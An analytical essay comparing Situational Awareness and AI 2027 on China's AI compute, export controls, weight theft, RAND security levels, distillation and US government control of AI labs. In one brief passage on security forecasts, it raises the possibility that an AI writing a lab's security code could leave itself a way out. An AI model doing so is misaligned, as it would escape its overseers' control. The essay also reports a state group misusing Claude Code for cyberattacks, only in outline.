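A post on the forum LessWrong, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, drew the opposite lesson from Huawei's progress and complained that the scenario's forecast of chip production almost ignores China. A reply from the scenario's team said China would still be well behind in 2027 but would have "a very serious chance" of overtaking after 2030.

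### The datacentre at Horinger

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has one of China's largest AI datacentres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on and around its buildings. From the amount of heat this equipment could remove, they estimated that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were available when each building opened, allowing four months between sale and installation.

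Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* concludes that the site's three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's datacentre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI projects that the Huawei site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

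The Horinger campus is evidence for the scenario's view that chips are the limit. Land and electricity have been easier to find than chips, and whole villages have made way for the campus. Yew and Wen (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026) report that China's enormous expansion of electricity supply could help it narrow the gap with the US. That fits Aschenbrenner's account of Chinese construction, but at Horinger the extra power mostly compensates for less efficient chips.

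Horinger is also evidence against the scenario's account of centralisation. In the scenario, Tianwan has the equivalent of 2 million H100s in February 2027, about 25 times as many as Horinger has now. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and neither is at Tianwan. By August 2026 Horinger had received about 11 per cent of all the 910Cs Huawei had made, whereas the scenario's government sends over 80 per cent of new chips to a single place.

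### How far export controls have held

Export controls have worked best on manufacturing equipment. According to Epoch AI, SMIC won't be able to make transistors denser than those of a 5 nm process until at least the end of the decade, because it lacks advanced lithography machines. Many finished chips have still reached China despite the controls on them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted the chips available to China by every route it could identify.

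| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in datacentres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what it would take to train and run China's models, arrived at nearly the same total, which is about an eighth of the world's AI compute. That is close to the scenario's 12 per cent, but the scenario's figure covers only chips inside China. Without rented chips, China's share falls to about 9 per cent. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates that since 2022 about 10 per cent of AI compute has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United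 States.

Beijing can't centralise the rented chips at a secure site in China, and foreign governments could cut off access to them. Even if China could pool all the compute in the table, it would have little more than half as much as Google, which holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That is close to the two-to-one ratio between OpenBrain and DeepCent. With only the chips in China, a merged Chinese project would have just over a third of Google's compute.

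Smuggling is the hardest part of China's chip supply to measure. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. The AI Futures Project notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible for enforcement, has a budget of only $200 million.

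Washington could also increase China's supply by allowing more chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. ChinaTalk excluded H200 orders from its count because regulators had not yet decided on them. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that some Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where licences exist.

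Policy reversed in November 2026, when Washington and the American laboratories acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). In AI 2027, the White House tightens chip restrictions in August 2027. If the November 2026 measures work, China's share of compute could fall faster than in the scenario, because Huawei produces too few chips to make up the loss.

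### Beijing has not merged its laboratories

In June 2026, when the fictional nationalisation begins, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng was strengthening his control of the company. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang decided to lead its funding round himself and repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing AGI. By October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion more with backing from Tencent, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). DeepCent's name seems to combine DeepSeek and Tencent, but an investment by one in the other is far from nationalisation.

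Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large firms from other parts of the technology industry that are now developing their own language models. Osawa compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash taking on OpenAI in the United States.

In *AI 2027*, the merger of Chinese AI companies starts with a secret exchange of ideas, which outsiders might miss. But by the end of 2026, the companies are dividing work between their datacentres. Real companies doing that would have little reason to spend billions on competing models.

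China's mobilisation resembles the construction drive that Aschenbrenner expected more than the merger in AI 2027. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes the state's policy as "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism", which means roughly that the state provides infrastructure and supervises several companies. Hart reports that the industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years.

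Even meeting that target may not raise China's share of world compute. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites an official speech that put China's capacity at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If both figures use the same measure, the target implies growth of about 44 per cent a year. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI compute will grow by 125 per cent a year until the end of 2027.

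Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, has since described a more patient Chinese strategy, called "fast follow", in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. China gives itself ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it uses smuggling and stolen technology to stay within a year or two of the United States, and tries to beat it at applying AI. This strategy fits the events of 2026 better than a crash programme at Tianwan does. It would also be a poor plan if an intelligence explosion came in 2027, which suggests that China's leaders don't expect one.

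### Chinese models and the chips behind them

China's best-known models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The best open-weight models in the world are Chinese. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, DeepCent works in a guarded zone cut off from outside networks.

These models are closer to the American frontier than they were when Aschenbrenner wrote. He noted that Yi-Large, a Chinese model about as good as GPT-4, had come out more than a year after it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which could compete with a model OpenAI had released only a month earlier. *AI 2027* warns in a footnote that the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had a comparable model for several months before releasing one. Public releases may also understate the gap in 2026, since the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released.

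Parekh, one commentator, estimates the American lead at nine months in late November 2026, up from a range of three to six months. The earlier range is consistent with the six-month lead that AI 2027 gives for mid-2026. Chinese companies stayed that close without merging, which supports Aschenbrenner's warning not to count China out. They also relied heavily on American chips and the outputs of American models, so the wider lead supports AI 2027's view that restricting chips can hold them back.

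DeepSeek is now trying to reduce that dependence. It reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a new datacentre in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Each has roughly half the computing power of an H100, so the order would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, similar to the capacity of Horinger.

Training a leading model on Chinese chips is harder than running one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether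 that is plausible, along with leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's systems. If Meituan's claim is true, Aschenbrenner was right that China can train large models on its own chips, though it still has far fewer of them.

### The risk to Taiwan

A country short of chips might try to cut off its rival's supply. In *AI 2027*, Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips, and Communist Party members discuss blockading or invading the island as early as mid-2026. China and the United States both move forces around Taiwan after the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027. By August, Chinese hawks are pressing for action, while Chinese approaches about arms control fail.

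Aschenbrenner also sees a danger that China will invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. He notes that some analysts expect China to be ready to invade by 2027, around when he expects AGI. He compares the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan to most of the world's uranium being in Berlin in 1960.

An attack would stop new chips from arriving but leave existing ones running, so in the scenario it would come too late to help China much. In August 2027 progress is 13 times as fast as normal, and almost all of it comes from better algorithms, so the pace would fall only to 12.5 if compute stopped growing. In early 2026 the same halt would cut the pace from 1.25 to 0.75, a loss of 40 per cent. On these figures, China has the most to gain from attacking before the intelligence explosion, when its leaders are least sure that one is coming. If progress is slower than in the scenario,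 an attack would remain useful for longer.

A war would also hurt China, whose economy Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as America's. Chinese AI companies may become less vulnerable as Huawei uses up its TSMC dies, which Epoch AI expects to happen in 2026, and shifts production to SMIC. But a war would still cut off their supply of new Nvidia chips, whether smuggled or rented, because TSMC makes those too.

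## Theft of model weights and research secrets

China could also narrow the gap by stealing American AI, which would cost far less than a war over Taiwan. Aschenbrenner thinks a well-timed theft would wipe out the American lead. In *AI 2027*, China steals an advanced model but is still two months behind the US six months later.

### What Aschenbrenner fears

In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner complains that American laboratories claim to be building the most powerful weapon the country has ever had, yet guard it the way an ordinary start-up guards its software.

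In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner didn't think stolen weights mattered much in 2024, because a copy of GPT-4 would have done little for China. They would matter once AI could do AI research. His worst fear is that China steals such a model just before an intelligence explosion. China could immediately use copies of it to do AI research, even if its own models were far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish." Both countries would then rush ahead with no time to make superintelligence safe.

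*Situational Awareness* argues that algorithmic secrets need protection years earlier than model weights, because laboratories were already discovering in 2024 how to build AGI. It roughly estimates that export controls make compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories. Leaked secrets could easily cancel that out, since by its estimate a few years' worth are equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more compute. It predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026.

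Much of Aschenbrenner's evidence is anecdotal. He describes thousands of employees with access to important secrets, hardly any background checks, and researchers who talk too freely at parties. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed, without offering evidence, that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. His stronger evidence is that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any laboratory, rated its own security at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

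Aschenbrenner's historical example is the German atomic bomb programme. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him, with difficulty, not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got the measurement wrong. With no published figure to check against, the Germans turned to heavy water, a mistake Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their programme. The story shows how valuable one unpublished result can be, but Fermi's result was easier to protect than an AI lab's secrets, because only a few people knew it and none of them had job offers from Germany.

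In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner says he thinks AI laboratories could keep their research secrets if they tried. Perhaps only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, and a company could vet and monitor them closely. Trading firms already protect ideas that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Protecting model weights from China would be much harder and require the government's help. One security expert told him that even after a private company's crash security programme, China could probably steal the weights if that were its top priority.

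Some people object that strict security would slow research. Aschenbrenner replies that a country is better off making progress at 90 per cent speed and keeping the results than going at full speed and having everything stolen. That is true if those are the only two options, but the slowdown benefits the country less if many ideas would reach China anyway, as the AI Futures Project expects.

Besides China, Aschenbrenner worries about Russia, Iran and North Korea, and about terrorists who might steal a model and remove its safeguards. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) likewise concludes that other powers have probably penetrated the laboratories, although it considers only China able to compete seriously in AI. A small state would not have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion with a stolen model, but it would need far fewer to get help with hacking or designing a weapon.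 The danger from these thieves is therefore more that they would misuse a model than that the United States would lose the AI race to them.

### The theft of Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, a copy of Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent in early 2026. China's intelligence agencies constantly collect algorithmic secrets from OpenBrain, but stealing the weights is a much bigger operation. The agencies think they can do it perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose in mid-2026 between taking Agent-1 and waiting for a better model that might be out of reach by then.

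In *AI 2027*, China waits instead of stealing Agent-1, which seems the right choice given the estimates in the scenario's security supplement. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that DeepCent's own models make its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by December 2026. A stolen Agent-1 would have offered about the same speed-up, so it would have been useful for only a few months. Agent-2, by contrast, triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027.

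In AI 2027, Chinese spies and hackers copy Agent-2's weights from OpenBrain's servers in February 2027. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors the company's network detects the transfer, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House. Military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because 40 per cent of China's AI compute is by then at the walled-off Tianwan site.

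Sabotage works better later in the forecast, as the gap in hacking ability grows. Dean estimates that American attacks lower DeepCent's progress multiplier by 3 per cent in April 2027, 10 per cent in August and 40 per cent in December. Chinese attacks never lower OpenBrain's by more than 5 per cent.

In AI 2027, China doesn't steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. Agent-3's weights take up about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes so many of its fast internet connections that copying the weights would take more than three months. China could still mount a larger operation, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would have advance warning.

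This defence depends on the size of the file. Dean expects the best model to shrink from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 in December as algorithms improve, which would halve the time needed to copy it. A thief also might not need the whole file. If much of a model's ability comes from the last stages of training, a much smaller file might contain most of what China lacks. In that case a second theft in 2027 would be quite likely, and the stolen model would be far more powerful than the first.

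OpenBrain has more trouble protecting its ideas. In *AI 2027*, its employees still work in an ordinary San Francisco office in May 2027 and live with people from rival companies. The Defense Department's contract gives employees two months to get security clearances. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathizers, whom it considers likely whistleblowers. One spy, who isn't Chinese, remains. By the time wiretaps expose the spy in August, China has learned how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4.

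### RAND's security levels

Both works use a scale that RAND published in 2024. Each level describes the strongest attackers that a company could reliably keep out.

| Level | Attackers | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million |
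| SL4 | Intelligence agencies and state-backed groups in their routine work, with about 100 people | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations, with about 1,000 people | Up to $1 billion |

Dean splits the scale in two because a company can guard its weights well and its ideas badly. To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95 per cent chance of stopping that level's attackers from stealing its best model within two months. For secrets, Dean imagines the most useful 10 kilobytes of information from the past month's research, about a few pages of text. The company must have a 95 per cent chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of it.

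In his forecast for the fictional OpenBrain, "staff with access" are employees who may see more than a tenth of the month's most sensitive information. Compromised staff are those who pass it to China, willingly or under pressure.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Level for secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
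| Staff with access | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Compromised staff | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The supplement is inconsistent about when OpenBrain reaches level 5, the last step, in protecting its secrets. The table gives December 2027, while the text gives 2028, after another three to six months of work.

Protection for research secrets lags behind protection for weights because secrets contain so little data. Dean writes that stealing secrets takes about a millionth of the bandwidth needed to steal weights, and gives the figures as 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month. But those figures differ by a factor of about two billion, and this correction strengthens his argument. OpenBrain can protect 10 terabytes of weights by slowing its connections, but that won't stop someone from memorising a page of notes.

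Dean bases his estimates of compromised staff on the Manhattan Project, where he puts the share of spies among the 1,000 most important employees at roughly 0.5 per cent. He raises it to 1 per cent in 2026 as China tries harder. After that, OpenBrain needs fewer people because AI does most of the research, and can restrict access without losing much speed.

Dean also asked security professionals how likely it was that a US government project with 200 top researchers, chosen to avoid spies, would include at least one spy or coerced person. They said 51 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for a Chinese project. If each researcher is equally likely to be compromised, 51 per cent implies a risk of about 0.36 per cent per person. A group of 100 would then have about a 30 per cent chance of including at least one compromised person. On these numbers, Dean's figure of zero for December 2027 is the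 most likely outcome, but it is far from certain.

### What the security professionals expected

The polls come from two events run by FAR.Labs, an AI safety workspace in Berkeley. At a workshop in November 2024, 27 of the 30 participants answered, and 21 of them (78 per cent) agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a frontier American model before 2030. Seventeen thought that no company would reach level 5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. Fifteen doubted that the government could get a whole AI project to level 5 within six months, even if this were its top defence priority and it had more than $100 billion to spend.

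These are small groups, and people who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about it more than most of their colleagues do. The second poll, in January 2025, had only ten participants. Some of their answers were less favourable to the story than Dean's own forecasts:

| Question | Average answer | What Dean assumes |
|---|---|---|
| If a state steals frontier weights in 2027, will the US government find out in under a month? | 46.9% | It does |
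| Will OpenAI's Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, reach level 5 before 2028? | 41.5% | The leading US project does, for weights |

Dean justifies both assumptions by pointing to the speed of AI progress and the amount of government involvement in the scenario. That is reasonable for a story in which AI can do much of the security work. But the first assumption is important because if OpenBrain hadn't noticed the theft, it would have had less reason to tighten its security, and China could have come back for Agent-3.

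Dean allows about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5 for weights. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that level 5 could require five years of research and development. In a talk called *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, said it aims to make level 5 possible for American laboratories within three years. Unlike these two timelines, Dean's assumes superhuman AI engineers. He acknowledges that an AI that writes most of the security code could leave a way out for itself.

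### How much the stolen model helps China

Aschenbrenner expects a theft at the worst moment to erase the American lead. In *AI 2027*, the theft nearly erases it for a few months, as Dean's progress multipliers show.

| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| OpenBrain's advantage | 1.3 times | 1.25 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |

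Two months after the theft, DeepCent's algorithms are improving almost as fast as OpenBrain's, but by August they are improving less than half as fast. The stolen model goes out of date quickly because OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day and has Agent-3 a month after the theft. DeepCent also needs time to get its copy running well and has only half as much compute as OpenBrain.

In AI 2027, the theft shortens China's lag from about six months to two, but AI progress speeds up so much that China's AI ends up further behind in capability. In mid-2026, overall progress is only 1.25 times its normal pace, so a six-month lag equals seven or eight months of ordinary progress. In August 2027, a two-month lag equals 18 to 26 months of ordinary progress. The gap would be even larger if China had not stolen Agent-2.

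The two works describe thefts of different models, so this doesn't refute Aschenbrenner. He fears the theft of an AI that can replace human researchers. Agent-2, the model stolen in *AI 2027*, is almost as good as the best people at running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at choosing which to run. Agent-4 is much closer to what he had in mind, and nobody steals it in the story. *AI 2027* therefore assumes that OpenBrain's security will hold when a theft would matter most.

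AI 2027 doesn't test the claim in Situational Awareness about algorithmic secrets either. China gets them steadily until August 2027, so the scenario doesn't show how far ahead OpenBrain would have been if it had kept them from China.

### Spies and break-ins up to December 2026

No theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign state is publicly known. The clearest case of espionage is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files on the company's AI chips and software while working with Chinese start-ups. Situational Awareness notes that Ding evaded Google's monitoring by very simple means and was caught only after careless mistakes. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Because of what he took, the case supports the paper's warnings about trade secrets more than those about weights.

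Other incidents show that outsiders can get into the laboratories' systems. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The same article describes how an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day the model's limited release began.

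The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives Anthropic's account of what appears to be the same incident. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, and they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They took no weights and could use the model only on Anthropic's computers, until Anthropic cut them off. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, an AI monitor catches the theft of the weights as it happens.

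CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, hacked OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. RAND defines its security levels partly by how much money and how many people the attackers have. As AI makes hacking cheaper, a small team can do what once took a large one, and a company has to keep improving its defences just to stay at the same level. Anthropic has seen this among criminals and spies, and warns in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets, and with fewer resources.

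Security at OpenAI and Anthropic is now close to what Dean predicted. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December that puts both companies at or just below RAND's level 3, at which a company can keep out criminals but not a determined state. Dean forecast level 3 for OpenBrain's weights in December 2026.

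Anthropic disputes the assessment because RAND did not have access to Anthropic's internal systems. But Anthropic admitted much the same in its own August risk report, which says that its current safeguards cannot handle sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown hacking methods, and that no other frontier developer does better. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, says that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

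Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that to improve security, the companies would have to isolate their systems, control their supply chains better and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow their research. Aschenbrenner described this trade-off in 2024, and competition still gives each company a reason to delay these measures. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, and Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks it should require the companies to do more.

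Research secrets have become valuable for reasons that neither work emphasises. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects banking and government communications. Faisal points out that an adversary who stole them could in theory read huge amounts of Western data. Such a discovery might fit in a short document, which would make it harder to protect than any model's weights.

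It is impossible to say whether the key AGI breakthroughs leaked by June 2026, as Aschenbrenner predicted, because the best spying leaves no public trace. Chinese companies did quickly master reinforcement learning, one of the methods he hoped America would keep to itself. DeepSeek used it to train R1 and then published its training method. The companies' speed could equally be due to stolen ideas or to good researchers working on an obvious problem.

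### Copying a model through its answers

There is much better evidence that Chinese companies have learned from American models by using them. In distillation, a developer collects a model's outputs and trains another model on them, without seeing the original model's weights or needing to break into anything. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation as a way to capture a model's answers and learn how it reasons.

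In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation attacks on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The laboratories may be able to block companies that question their models directly, but *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that it is harder to stop them from buying other people's conversations with the models. China has threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tries to constrain Chinese AI.

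These campaigns are some evidence against Andreessen's claim about nightly downloads. A company that already had the weights and research of every American laboratory would have little reason to collect millions of chatbot answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because China's intelligence agencies might have stolen material they don't share with companies.

Distillation is probably enough for a country that wants to stay a few months behind. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In the same article, the security expert Alex Stamos cautions that China may have better models that it hasn't released.

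A company can distil a model, by training its own model on the other's answers, only if it can use that model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 to itself for AI research, and the public gets only a weaker version of Agent-3 in July 2027. Outsiders therefore could not distil the models that matter most. The more American laboratories hold back their best systems, as they already do to some extent, the more China would gain from stealing them. Distillation also takes time and chips, whereas a stolen model is ready to run.

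Spies can also use American models without stealing them. Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of manipulating its Claude Code tool in September 2025 to attack about 30 targets around the world, some of them successfully, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. But the group had to work on Anthropic's servers, where the company could detect it and shut it out. If China stole the model, it would avoid that risk and could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

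Open weights also reduce the value of theft. Aschenbrenner expected secret methods to put the leading laboratories far ahead of open models, but the best open models are still only months behind. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) say China's embrace of open weights is closing the gap with the United States. A thief now gains only those months of progress, which may not justify a major operation while AI improves at its present speed but would be very valuable during an intelligence explosion.

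Open weights matter less to China than to North Korea or a terrorist group, either of which can download a model some months behind the frontier and run it without the safeguards that an American company applies on its own servers. Even perfect security at OpenAI and Anthropic would only delay their access to a given level of AI until somebody published an equally good model.

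## How the US government takes control of AI companies

Aschenbrenner thinks only the government can protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that this reason alone makes a government project necessary. In *AI 2027*, too, officials first gain real control over OpenBrain because of security concerns. In both works, officials end up helping to run the leading AI company, but in *Situational Awareness* this happens earlier and with money from Congress.

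### What The Project would be

*IV. The Project* only sketches how the government's AGI effort would work. AI laboratories, the big cloud companies and the government might set up a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts. The laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are in the original), which the chapter compares to the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Congress would probably have to take part, because chips and power would cost trillions of dollars and the executive would need a check on its power.

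The few hundred researchers at the secure site would work in a SCIF, a room built for handling classified information. The government would vet them strictly, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. It would also guard the datacentres.

Aschenbrenner treats literal nationalisation as only one possibility, and expects something more like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He adds in a footnote that this would give private companies an unusually large role in handling such a powerful weapon. Companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. Readers can still easily take his account for a call to nationalise the industry. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, for example, describes it as a call for the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history.

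Still, the comparison with Boeing makes The Project sound more ordinary than it would be. Boeing competes with Lockheed Martin for contracts and can decide not to bid. A laboratory in The Project would have merged with its competitors, moved its best researchers to a guarded site and put its most important product under the government's chain of command. Its shareholders would still own it but would have lost most of the control that normally comes with ownership. *AI 2027* has a better term for this, "soft nationalization", in which the government directs and consolidates private companies without owning them outright.

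Aschenbrenner expects the companies to regain their commercial freedom once the most dangerous period is over. He thinks they will then develop civilian uses of superintelligence, while the government keeps the military ones. Boeing made a similar move when it used what it had learned from building the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers for the military to make the 707 airliner.

### What would set it off

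Aschenbrenner bases his prediction partly on how the US responded to Covid-19 in early 2020. In late February he was buying masks and betting against the stock market, while the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to see Broadway shows. Within weeks the whole country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. He expects the government to react to AI in the same way, doing little until the threat is close and then intervening heavily but clumsily.

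The Manhattan Project also started late. Albert Einstein warned the president about atomic bombs in 1939, in a letter Leo Szilard had drafted. The government formed a committee, and after months Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, or about $135,000 in today's money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

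Several things could bring about the same change of mind on AI. Aschenbrenner expects that as AI improves, scientists, executives and officials will come to agree that AGI is near. He also expects frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that helps a novice make a biological weapon or hacks into critical systems by itself. By then, he thinks, China will probably have started a serious AGI programme. He thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger.

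These historical examples are better evidence of when the government might act than of what it would do. During the pandemic, Washington funded vaccine research, bought doses in advance and helped manufacturers get supplies, but it didn't take over the drug companies. In 1941 there was no atomic bomb industry to take over. AI companies already have the researchers, the computers and hundreds of millions of customers, so the government could buy what they make instead of taking them over.

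*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that governments usually leave industries the military depends on in private hands. Armies need electricity, steel, explosives and computing, but private companies produce most of these, and the government is often not the largest customer. Nationalising such industries would be expensive, and countries have kept their military secrets and technological lead without doing so.

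Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will be more like nuclear weapons than like the internet. A few months' lead in electricity never let one country disarm another. If such a lead in AI could, a government would have good reason to want more control over AI companies than a supply contract gives it. But if the military benefits arrive gradually, it can buy AI the way it buys computers. The case for The Project therefore depends heavily on the fast intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expects.

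### From a contract to the Oversight Committee

In *AI 2027*, the government takes control of OpenBrain in small steps. In late 2026, the Defense Department contracts with the company for hacking, data analysis and research. The department uses its Other Transaction Authority, which allows agreements outside the normal procurement rules, and gives the contract a DX rating, the highest priority for supplies. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that its authors aren't at all confident in this arrangement and chose it to be concrete.

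In the April 2025 PDF of *AI 2027*, the department "quietly begins contracting OpenBrain directly". On the current website, it "quietly but significantly begins scaling up" its contracting. The new wording fits events better, because the Pentagon was already buying from the leading laboratories. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

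In AI 2027, about 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do by January 2027. Fifteen work in the White House and the rest in the Defense and Energy Departments, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the US AI Safety Institute. None are from Congress. OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because nobody else can stop the company. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts are too slow, divided, deferential to the president or poorly informed to do so. The White House can also do OpenBrain favours, such as cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing down its competitors.

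In February, in the AI 2027 scenario, someone in the administration suggests nationalising OpenBrain. Other cabinet officials call this premature, and a staffer writes the president a memo with options ranging from doing nothing new to full nationalisation. His advisers, technology industry leaders, tell him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs," so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's government contract. After Agent-2 is stolen, military staff join OpenBrain's security team, and employees later need security clearances and are wiretapped. By August the government and OpenBrain have also agreed on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres.

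All this gives officials a lot of influence over OpenBrain's security but hardly any over its research. The relationship also helps the company. In July, its American rivals call for regulation to slow it down, but they fail because OpenBrain already has the president's support.

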